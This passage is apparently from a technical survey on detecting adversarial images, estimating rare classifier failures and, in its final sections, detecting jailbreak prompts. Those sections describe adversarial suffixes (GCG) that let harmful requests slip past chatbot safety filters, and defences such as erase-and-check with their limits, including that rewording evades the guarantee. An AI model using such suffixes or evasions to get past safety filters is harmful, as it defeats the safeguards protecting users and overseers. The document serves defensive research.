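An aimed search from an unaltered image soon reaches a decision boundary, while random noise almost never does. Yu and his colleagues expected an attacker to have trouble imitating both properties at once. An altered image just past the boundary fails the noise test, but moving it deeper to pass that test increases the number of gradient steps needed to cross back.

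The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-101. The informed attacker tried to fool the classifier and satisfy all three measurements at once, and could change each colour value by up to 0.1, which is often visible. The table gives detection rates at a 20 per cent false-alarm rate for three attacker learning rates, which control the size of the attacker's steps.

| Attacker's learning rate | Noise alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | All three measurements |
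|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The first two columns move in opposite directions, as predicted. When the attacker took large steps, it evaded the noise test almost entirely, but the step-count test caught most of its images. The lowest combined detection rate was 49 per cent, or 26 per cent when false alarms were limited to 10 per cent. An older detector, which compares the classifier's answers before and after simplifying the image, caught almost none of the altered images under the same conditions.

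On CIFAR-10, the lowest detection rates were 37 per cent with 20 per cent false alarms and 19 per cent with 10 per cent false alarms. Yu and colleagues attribute these weaker results to the data. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated random noise of only σ = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network, and they argue that lower-dimensional images also lie further from the decision boundary. They advise against using the detector where unaltered images lack the two properties it relies on, tolerance of random noise and closeness to a decision boundary.

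Uninformed attackers did much worse. When they could change each colour value by 0.03, the detector caught about 98 per cent of their ImageNet images with 5 per cent false alarms.

The directed part of the detector is slow. Checking an unaltered ImageNet image took about 5 seconds, of which the noise test took 0.07 seconds and the search for any other class took 4.5. To keep false alarms down, the detector must let that search run for many steps before stopping it. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to shorten this kind of search. Successful attacks often need fewer than 10 steps, but some images need thousands, and a search that will never succeed often starts to cycle. Stopping when a cycle appears cut the number of steps about tenfold on several ImageNet networks, though the experiments tested attacks, not detectors.

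### Why the two tests do not exclude each other

The flat-boundary model shows a gap in the argument. In that model, an image's stability under noise and the number of steps a directed search takes both depend only on the image's distance to the boundary. The noise test sets a minimum distance, and the step count sets a maximum. Unaltered images pass both tests, so some distances must fall between the two limits, and an altered image at one of those distances would pass too. A failed attack cannot establish whether such altered images exist for real networks.

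Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, including both of these detectors, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. On CIFAR-10, every image they altered fooled the classifier, and the detector from *The Odds are Odd* caught none of them. They changed each colour value by at most 8 levels, the same limit under which Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4 per cent. The detector's false-alarm rate is above zero, so it flagged these altered images less often than it flags unaltered ones.

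Roth and colleagues' detector relied on the false assumption that all altered images share the peculiarities of those that standard attacks produce. The scores shift strongly under noise when an image is so close to the boundary that noise often changes the classifier's answer, or when the classifier is unusually confident in its answer. Attacks that look for the shortest perturbation, such as Carlini–Wagner, produce images close to the boundary, while projected gradient descent produces images that the classifier labels with unusual confidence. The informed attacker in Roth and colleagues' own test made its images stable under noise but left them with abnormally high confidence, which the detector could still pick up. Tramèr and colleagues found altered images with ordinary stability and ordinary confidence.

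A second version of the detector used ten sources of noise instead of one and needed thousands of noisy runs per image. It caught 10 per cent of images altered by an earlier, weaker attack by Tramèr and colleagues, while the one-source version caught 17 per cent. More tests create more chances of a false alarm, so each threshold has to let more images through to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

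The detector of Yu and colleagues failed just as badly. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and below 1 per cent on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0 per cent on both. The detector relied on the false assumption that an altered image could not be both stable under noise and close enough to the boundary for a gradient search to reach it quickly. Images with both properties lay between the original and a more deeply altered version, often within a narrow range. In their own informed attack, Yu and colleagues had pursued four goals at once, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one had dominated the others.

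Tramèr and colleagues also found a fault in how the detector measured distance. Projected gradient descent normally uses steps of fixed size, so the number of steps roughly indicates the distance covered. The detector instead took steps proportional to the gradient, whose length could be 0.00001 or less where the classifier was confident and as much as 1 where it was undecided. A high count could therefore mean a distant boundary or a tiny gradient. They thought the detector would probably have worked better with fixed-size steps, but did not test this.

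Even a carefully designed step count depends on which attack the detector runs. For this reason, *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) defines an image's difficulty as the average effort required across a family of attacks. The paper studies attacks that make object detectors miss people.

### Rejecting images that are too easy to attack

Yu and colleagues' detector rejects an image if an attack needs too many steps to change the classifier's answer. Other detectors reject an image if the attack needs too few, on the grounds that an attacker usually leaves an image close to the decision boundary. One of them, Attack as Defense (2021), attacks each incoming image, counts the steps until the answer changes, and compares the count with counts from training images. Related detectors instead measure the length of the perturbation that their own attack adds.

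In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) retested Attack as Defense on images altered by four kinds of attack. The table gives the average detection rate across the four, for two choices of the attack that the detector itself runs.

| Attack run by the detector | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: detected | ImageNet: false alarms |
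|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 94.0% | 13.4% | 99.3% | 12.4% |
| Boundary Attack (labels only) | 77.5% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 11.4% |

The false-alarm rates would be a serious problem where tampering is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 ImageNet images are altered. The gradient version would reject about 99 of them, along with about 12,400 unaltered images, so fewer than one in a hundred rejected images would actually be altered.

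Morimoto and colleagues did not report the running time per image or test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. The flat-boundary model suggests that such an attacker could move the image deeper until its step count matched that of an ordinary image.

### Recovering the label with a second attack

Rejecting an altered image is not always enough, because a car that discards a tampered picture of a stop sign still has to recognize the sign. Morimoto and colleagues therefore attack the altered image again, using gradients to lower the score of the classifier's current label until the label changes. They treat the new label as that of the original image.

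This works best when the first attack stopped near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, repeated gradient steps produced altered images an average of 0.27 from their originals. The second attack had to move them only about 0.0008, or about one three-hundredth as far, to change the answer again.

A random version of the same idea adds noise to copies of the altered image and takes a majority vote. Morimoto and colleagues adapted a text defence into such a method, using 25 noisy copies per image and trying several fixed noise lengths. The table compares this method with the second attack on 1,000 altered images for each combination of dataset and first attack. The noise columns show the result for the best length in each case, which favours noise because a defender would not know that length in advance.

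| First attack | CIFAR-10: noise | CIFAR-10: second attack | ImageNet: noise | ImageNet: second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 57.0% | 99.2% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 79.7% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| DeepFool | 69.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 81.8% | 100% | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 71.8% | 100% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Local search | 17.0% | 91.1% | 42.1% | 98.1% |

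The noise results are better than they would be if the decision boundary were flat. From a point just past a flat boundary, slightly less than half of all random steps would lead back to the original class, so a majority vote should usually fail. The 98.8 per cent success rate implies that well over half of the surrounding directions lead back. Morimoto and colleagues conclude that the altered images lie in regions of wrong answers that protrude into the original class, which is consistent with the cones that Roth and colleagues described.

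In Roth and colleagues' experiments, noise did not generally restore the label, probably because their altered images were further past the decision boundary. A change of 8 levels in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, more than six times the 0.27 in Morimoto and colleagues' test. The noise level also matters. On CIFAR-10, noise of length 10 restored at most about 15 per cent of labels for any attack, because it moves many of the noisy copies into unrelated classes.

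Noise did worst against local search, an attack that repeatedly changes a few pixels by large amounts, using the model's scores but not its gradients. Local search moved CIFAR-10 images by 5.8 on average, far more than the other attacks in the table, yet the second attack still recovered 91.1 per cent of labels. The second perturbation was almost perpendicular to the first, with a cosine of 0.001, so it did not undo the original change. To recover a label, it only had to reach some part of the original class's region.

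The second attack is less reliable when the first attack targets certain classes. Morimoto and colleagues tested this by targeting the class that the classifier ranked fifth for the original image. When the first attack took a single gradient step towards that class, the second recovered only 12 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels and about 15 per cent of ImageNet labels. With repeated smaller steps in the first attack, the second recovered about 85 per cent or more. In its failures, the second attack led into a third class, either because that class lay between the other two or because the gradient pointed the wrong way. The attacker in this test did not know about the second attack, and an attacker who did could probably find such cases more often.

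The method also needs a good detector to run first, because if the detector wrongly flags an unaltered image, the second attack replaces a correct label with a wrong one. With Attack as Defense on ImageNet, the combined system gave the right label for 98 per cent of altered images but only 88 per cent of unaltered ones.

### Detectors trained against informed attackers

A detector can also learn from the images that get past it. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to a classifier and trained the detector on altered images. Some of these images came from an attacker that could use the gradients of both networks and adapted as the detector improved.

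Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, use a similar strategy. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to give the correct label for images that fool the classifier. The detector rejects an image when the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer. It uses neither random noise nor boundary distance, but the table shows how well a recent detector performs against informed attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector. Each detection rate is measured at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The second attack limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 3.0 instead of limiting the change to each colour value.

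| Dataset | Up to 8 levels per colour value | Euclidean length up to 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The detector was trained only on perturbations with a limit on the change to each value. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it did worse than guessing against perturbations with a limit on total length instead. The length limit also allows longer perturbations on those datasets, up to 3.0, while changing each value by up to 8 levels gives a length of at most 1.74. On STL-10, whose photographs are normally 96 × 96 pixels, changing every value by 8 levels gives a length of about 5.2, so the per-value limit allows longer perturbations there. This may explain why the order of the detection rates also reverses.

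The verifier is much faster than a search for the boundary. Checking an image takes one run of each network, or about 0.4 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, while Yu and colleagues' detector takes more than 5 seconds on an unaltered CIFAR-10 image. The times come from different computers and networks, but that can't explain all of such a large gap.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that training against attacks can keep a detector partly effective. One of their thirteen defences used a set of adversarially trained detectors to classify images and reject suspicious ones. Their attack reduced the defence's accuracy on altered images from 55 to 37 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and further searching made little difference. An ordinary classifier with adversarial training was more accurate than this.

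Detectors without such training still fail as the earlier ones did. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes to an image that don't change the classifier's answer. A detector that compared an image's activations with those of unaltered images caught all of the altered images when the attacker ignored the detector, but none when the attacker took it into account.

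## Estimating rare failures without millions of random draws

For random perturbations such as camera grain, the relevant measure is how often they cause a misclassification. Random sampling measures that frequency directly, but it needs a very large number of draws when failures are rare. Several methods reduce that number by using scores, gradients or an assumption about the boundary's shape.

### How near and how often

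One classifier can have a smaller boundary distance r than another and still have a smaller crossing probability p. Suppose classifier A has a flat boundary at distance 1 from an image, plus a tiny round region of wrong answers at distance 0.1. Classifier B has only a flat boundary, at distance 0.3. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, B fails on 0.13 per cent of noisy copies and A practically never fails. A is therefore the better choice against camera grain, but it is worse against an attacker, who can search for the tiny region.

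Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that the probability of failure, p, is often the more useful number. The usual alternative, formal verification, proves whether any failure exists within a stated range of inputs. If failures exist, it doesn't show how common they are, and it is too slow for large networks. They accept that the nearest failure may matter more when a capable adversary chooses the input.

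### What plain sampling costs

The share of failures among N random draws is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability p, whatever the shape of the boundary. When p is small, the estimate's standard deviation is about √(p/N), so its relative error is about 1/√(Np). Since Np is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures.

For p = 10⁻⁹ this takes 10¹¹ draws, which is about three years of sampling at a thousand queries a second. Even the 3/p draws that make at least one failure likely would take more than a month.

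### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Multilevel splitting avoids waiting for failures by rewarding samples that come close to one. It needs a score that rises towards zero as a sample approaches failure. For an image classifier, Webb and colleagues use the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw N noisy copies of the image and score each one.
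2. Set a level at the score that the best tenth of the copies reach, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are N copies again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the level reaches zero. Multiply together the shares of copies that survived each stage.

The random steps in stage 4 must also preserve the original noise distribution. Webb and colleagues used uniform noise, so a step is acceptable if it stays inside the permitted range and above the level.

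Suppose the boundary is flat and lies 6σ from the image, which makes p almost exactly 10⁻⁹ under Gaussian noise. The tenth of the first copies closest to the boundary have moved at least 1.28σ towards it. The next levels are at 2.33σ, 3.09σ and 3.72σ, and the ninth is at 6σ, so copies can reach the boundary in stages instead of in a single random draw.

In the ideal case, the N samples at each stage are independent and a tenth of them survive on average. The relative variance of the measured share is then 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N. Small relative variances add when estimates are multiplied, so nine stages give 81/N. A relative error of 10 per cent is a relative variance of 0.01, which requires N = 8,100 samples a stage, or 72,900 in total. For p = 10⁻ᵏ there are k stages, and the total is 900k². Going from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ therefore multiplies the ideal total by four, while plain sampling would need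 a billion times as many draws.

That calculation assumes fresh, independent samples at every stage, but stage 3 produces duplicates. Moving the copies apart takes small steps, each requiring a query. With 1,000 steps per copy, the eight rounds of movement take about 65 million queries, still roughly 1,500 times fewer than plain sampling. By the same arithmetic, splitting takes fewer queries than plain sampling at p = 10⁻⁶ but more at 10⁻⁵, where failures are more common.

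### How well splitting worked

Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work on formal verification had supplied 500 properties for the network to satisfy and shown that 172 of them could be violated. With 10,000 samples per stage and 1,000 steps per sample, splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion plain random draws missed eight. Both methods found no violations of the other 328.

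They then tested larger image classifiers under uniform noise.

| Network | Plain draws | Time for plain sampling | Time for splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection, 6 inputs | 10 billion | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 5 billion | 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100, about 2 million parameters | 5 million | 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The estimates agreed closely with those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling could produce one. But 5 million draws keep the relative error within 10 per cent only for failure probabilities of at least 2 in 100,000, so nothing independent confirms the results for rarer failures of the CIFAR-100 network. Memory also limited the test on that network to 300 samples a stage, which would give a relative error of about 50 per cent at a probability of 10⁻⁹ even under ideal conditions. An error of that size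 is hard to see on a graph that spans many powers of ten.

If the copies don't move far enough between stages, they remain too similar and the estimate becomes biased. CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST, up to 2,000 per copy, and rarer failures needed more than common ones. Webb and colleagues kept a tenth of the samples at each stage because keeping half, which should in theory reduce the variance, introduced bias.

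Splitting can also miss a failure if the score doesn't rise as inputs approach it. In classifier A, if the wrong class's score rises only inside the pocket, selecting the highest-scoring copies moves them towards the distant flat boundary instead. If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum (e⁻²⁵⁰ in one experiment). They then report a failure probability of zero, which doesn't prove that no failure exists.

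### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws from a distribution under which failures are more common. To correct for the change, it weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. The average weight over all draws, counting non-failures as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability p.

If the tester knows the normal to the flat boundary at 6σ, they can centre the noise on the nearest boundary point instead of on the image, so that half the draws fail. Each failure is counted with a weight of at most about 15 in a billion. Given the spread of these weights, about 690 draws are enough for a relative error of 10 per cent, compared with 10¹¹ from the original noise.

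The saving disappears if the tester doesn't know the normal. In 3,072 dimensions, moving the centre by 6σ in a random direction typically shifts it only 0.11σ along the normal. Even if that shift is toward the boundary, the failure rate rises only from about one in a billion to two in a billion. The estimate will almost certainly be zero. It is still technically unbiased, because on extremely rare occasions it would be huge. Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling scales poorly with dimension.

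### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on three small language models with one, two and four layers. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. A "failure" meant that one chosen token got the highest score. Wu and Hilton generated random input text by drawing each token independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code.

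They ran each model on 4.3 billion random texts to establish the true frequencies, and chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method then had a budget of roughly 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to expect even one success. They compared four methods:

- **Independent token gradients.** This importance sampler uses gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the target's score, and draws helpful tokens more often. It treats each position in the text separately.
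- **Metropolis–Hastings.** This importance sampler takes a random walk through whole texts. It replaces one token at a time, with gradients guiding the choice, and spends more time on texts that give the target a high score.
- **Quadratic logit decomposition.** This method uses the model's activations, the numbers inside it, just before the final layer. It finds the shortest change in this space that would make the model output the target, after rescaling the space so that its coordinates are uncorrelated. It splits each activation vector into a part along that direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. The 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion synthetic activation vectors.
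- **Gaussian fit.** This baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from Wu and Hilton's squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 5 means estimates were typically five times too high or too low. The table uses the best constant guess in place of plain sampling.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
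|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian fit | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Independent token gradients | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Independent token gradients did best on the smallest model and got steadily worse as layers were added. Wu and Hilton think larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which a method that treats each position separately can't exploit. Accuracy also depended on the kind of text. On the four-layer model, Metropolis–Hastings was typically off by a factor of 2.8 for prompts that set up a word pattern and by a factor of 9 for Spanish words. Independent token gradients did better on the Spanish words, where they were typically off by a factor of 6.4.

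Both importance samplers return zero unless they find a text that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton give an extreme example, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that no feasible search can find an input that produces it. The probability of a given code is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Quadratic logit decomposition can handle rare outputs without finding a triggering text, but it assumes that the two parts of each activation vector are independent. With far more samples it improved and then levelled off, and it still did worse than the importance samplers. This suggests that the independence assumption is the main problem, since more samples would have removed random error.

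### Splitting inside the model

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to the same three models. Its method, GA-AMLS, moves the activation vectors just before the final layer, because tokens are discrete and text can't be changed in small random steps. The method tracks the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and raises the level this difference must reach until the target has the highest score.

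Parulekar and Liu fit a probability distribution to activations from real inputs and use its gradient to guide each step, so that the activations don't drift to values the model would never produce. A normal distribution fit poorly because extreme activations are more common than it predicts. In tuning, its median loss was five times that of a distribution with heavier tails. Plain random steps had about twice the median loss of gradient-guided ones, despite taking twice as many steps.

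The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens. GA-AMLS was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better than quadratic logit decomposition on all three models under squared logarithmic error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

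This also differs from Wu and Hilton's experiments, in which both importance samplers did better than quadratic logit decomposition. Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true frequencies, which replaced zeros with small positive numbers. A tester with a real rare failure doesn't know the true frequency and can't make this adjustment, so the unadjusted results are a better guide to practice.

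The ground-truth frequencies are imprecise for the rarest outputs. In 4.3 billion samples, an output with p = 10⁻⁹ appears about four times, which gives a relative error of 48 per cent. GA-AMLS can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. The experiments cover only models with up to four layers and a single output token.

Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues for estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The method changes the model's activations to make harmful answers common, samples from this altered model, and uses importance weights to recover the original frequency. It needed far fewer samples than plain sampling. Because the prompt is fixed, the randomness comes from the model's choice of words.

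### Inferring distance from errors under stronger noise

A tester can avoid having to sample rare events by increasing the noise until failures become common. If the boundary is flat, the formula r = −σΦ⁻¹(p) gives its distance r from the noise level σ and the error rate p. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance is 2.33σ. With 1,000 draws, the relative error in p is about 31 per cent, but the error in r is only about 5 per cent, because r changes slowly with p.

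Ford and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent found. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The largest deviation was for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose nearest known errors were further away than predicted.

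The prediction can be far off for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1 per cent of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", which implies a boundary at about 0.25. A search aimed at that class found an error at 0.19, reasonably close to the prediction. But a search that accepted any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Random noise had reached the large "miniature poodle" region but missed the much closer "indri" region.

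The inference is also less reliable in the other direction. Suppose a tester estimates r from 1,000 draws at the 1 per cent noise level, then uses it to calculate the failure rate at a noise level low enough to make p about 10⁻⁹. A 5 per cent error in r changes the calculated rate by a factor of about six, even if the boundary is perfectly flat.

Ford and colleagues used the noise test to check claims about new defences, which takes little compute. Several published ImageNet defences had defeated gradient attacks only by making gradients vanish, and none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. But the test can wrongly reject a defence that helps. An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small adversarial perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better under noise.

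### Classifying by majority vote

Randomised smoothing turns the flat-boundary formula into a guarantee by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and build a new one that returns the class the base classifier most often gives to noisy copies of an image. Let p_A be a lower bound on the winning class's probability. They proved that the new classifier's answer stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

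R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

provided that p_A is above one half.

Suppose the base classifier labels a noisy copy of an image "cat" with probability p_A, and an attacker shifts the image by some perturbation. The noisy copies shift with it, which may lower the share labelled "cat". Among all base classifiers with the same original p_A, this share falls most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. A shift of length ℓ lowers that classifier's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ℓ/σ), and "cat" keeps its majority as long as ℓ is less than R. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for boundaries of any shape.

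Cohen and colleagues also showed that p_A alone can't guarantee a radius larger than R. If the base classifier is linear, voting doesn't change its answers, and R equals the true distance to the boundary when p_A is known exactly.

The tester has to estimate p_A by sampling. If all n draws agree, the 99.9 per cent lower confidence bound is the value of p_A for which (p_A)ⁿ = 0.001. For 100,000 draws the bound is 0.99993, which gives a certified radius of 3.81σ.

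| Unanimous draws | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1 million | 4.35σ |
| 10 million | 4.83σ |
| 1 billion | 5.68σ |

When every draw agrees, going from 100,000 draws to a billion increases the radius by less than half. When some draws disagree, extra draws soon stop helping. If 99 per cent of 100,000 draws agree, the radius is 2.29σ, and if the true share is also 99 per cent, more draws would not raise it above 2.33σ.

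Using fewer draws therefore shrinks the radius much more for some images than for others. Going from 100,000 draws to 1,000 reduces it by about 35 per cent when the vote is unanimous, but only about 13 per cent when 99 per cent of the votes agree. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) criticises methods that cut the number of draws equally for every image, because the radius then declines unpredictably. Splitting might estimate very small failure rates with fewer queries, but Cohen and colleagues decided against using Webb's version because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee that holds with high probability.

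A larger σ increases the radius for a given vote but also makes images harder to recognise. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report the best σ they found for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the voted classifier gets right with a guarantee out to that radius.

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
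| Accuracy without perturbation | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |

A perturbation of length 1 is small for such a large image. It could change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each, or a single pixel by 255.

### Does certification need to find a failure?

Sutton and colleagues object that using noise to certify robustness is inefficient in high dimensions, because a tester may need exponentially many noisy copies to expect even one wrong answer. This is a sound objection to searching for a base classifier's failures with random noise. But smoothing doesn't need to find any failures, and its certificate is largest when the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label.

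If the draws miss the failures, the certified radius is still correct but smaller than it could be. Suppose the boundary is flat and σ = r/6, so that only one noisy copy in a billion crosses it. A tester who makes 100,000 draws will almost certainly see no failures and certify a radius of 0.64r. With σ = r/2, about 2.3 per cent of copies cross and the certified radius rises to 0.99r.

The objection is stronger if the noise has a fixed total length, as in Sutton and colleagues' Theorem 1. In 3,072 dimensions, noise of length 10r has σ = 0.18r, and 100,000 draws that all receive the same label certify a radius of 0.69r. In the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, the same length gives σ = 0.026r, and the same number of draws certifies only 0.10r. Certifying a radius of r with that noise would take more than 10³²⁹ draws. The practical remedy is to use a larger σ, and Cohen and colleagues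 point out that high-resolution images remain recognisable at higher noise levels than low-resolution ones.

The certificate covers only the vote. Classifier A, for example, has a pocket of wrong answers at distance 0.1. At σ = 0.1, 100,000 noisy copies would almost certainly all get the right label, which certifies the voted classifier out to 0.38. An attacker can still fool A itself with a step slightly longer than 0.1, but that step doesn't change the vote, because the noise moves almost every copy of the attacked image back out of the pocket. To get this protection, the owner has to run A many times on every image.

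## Detecting harmful prompts by changing their text

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and some also add a filter that labels each prompt harmful or safe before it reaches the chatbot. A jailbreak is a harmful request that someone has altered to get past these protections. As with tampered images, a detector receives only the altered version, but it can make small changes to that version and test whether the answer changes.

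A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which a tester can only delete, insert or replace. There are no intermediate values between tokens, so the tester cannot make small changes in arbitrary directions or locate the decision boundary by binary search along a straight line.

### Counting tokens instead of measuring length

For text, the number of changed tokens replaces the length of a perturbation. The boundary distance r corresponds to the smallest number of token changes that alters the answer, and direction corresponds to the choice of which tokens to change.

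Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens to an 80-token harmful request so that a filter misses it. Deleting those 20 leaves the original request, which the filter flags as harmful. But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 tokens from 100, so a detector that deletes 20 at random will almost never remove exactly the right ones. On average, it removes four of them and 16 tokens of the original request.

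The filter may start working again before all 20 are deleted. Random deletion succeeds about once in 94 million tries if a specific ten must be deleted, and about once in 1,500 if any ten are enough.

| Added tokens that must go | Chance, if they are particular tokens | Chance, if any of the 20 will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 99% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 4,900 | 36% |
| 10 | 1 in 94 million | 1 in 1,500 |
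| 20 | 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ |

Random edits therefore work well when changing almost any few tokens in the addition stops it from working, but they are nearly useless when the filter works again only after many specific tokens are removed.

### Checking every possible deletion

If the added tokens are known to come at the end, a detector can delete the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. As long as no more than 20 tokens were added, one of these shortened prompts is exactly the original request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a defence called erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on the prompt and every shortened version, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them.

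Let d be the largest number of tokens that erase-and-check erases. If the filter flags a request on its own, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag that request with any suffix of up to d tokens, because the bare request is among the versions it checks. This holds however the attacker found the suffix, even if the attacker knows about the detector. The detection rate on prompts with such suffixes is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on the original requests, which a tester can measure without running any attacks.

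Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. They asked Llama 2, a general language model, to classify prompts, and it flagged 92 per cent of 520 harmful requests. They also trained DistilBERT, a much smaller network, for the task, and it flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test set. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5 per cent.

The guarantee covers only added tokens. If the attacker rewords the request, the filter may not recognise any of the shortened versions. The number of shortened versions to check depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. The last column gives this number for a 100-token prompt and d = 20.

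| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | nd − d(d − 1)/2, for n tokens | 1,810 |
| Scattered anywhere | every set of up to d tokens | 7 × 10²⁰ |

With DistilBERT, checking every block of up to 20 tokens took 0.30 seconds per safe prompt, and checking every scattered set of up to six tokens took 28 seconds. These prompts were very short, averaging about 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt has about 6,500 sets of up to six tokens, while a 100-token prompt has about 1.3 billion.

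More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens erased from the end, erase-and-check wrongly flagged 3 per cent of safe prompts. Its accuracy fell faster when it had to check blocks anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT wrongly flagged only two of 120 safe prompts even with blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training data included shortened versions of safe prompts.

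The guarantee depends on requiring only one alarm. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote, modelled on randomised smoothing, over the same shortened prompts. They proved that the vote can't guarantee detection of a suffix longer than d/2, because most of the shortened prompts might still contain part of it. With d = 20, the vote's guarantee covers suffixes of up to ten tokens, half the length erase-and-check covers. A single alarm is acceptable here because an attacker has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful.

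### Three cheaper searches

Kumar and colleagues also tested three faster versions, all with the DistilBERT filter. They generated the test attacks with GCG, an automated method from 2023 that adds a nonsensical suffix to a prompt. With 20-token suffixes, the filter alone caught none of the altered prompts.

RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30 per cent of them, or six out of 20, it caught more than 90 per cent of the attacks. It would have caught only about 30 per cent if the filter had flagged nothing but the exact original request. The higher rate suggests that the filter typically flagged about six of the 20 versions, including some that kept a few added tokens or lost a few original ones. Random sampling works here because it draws from 20 well-chosen candidates instead of 5 × 10²⁰ sets of tokens.

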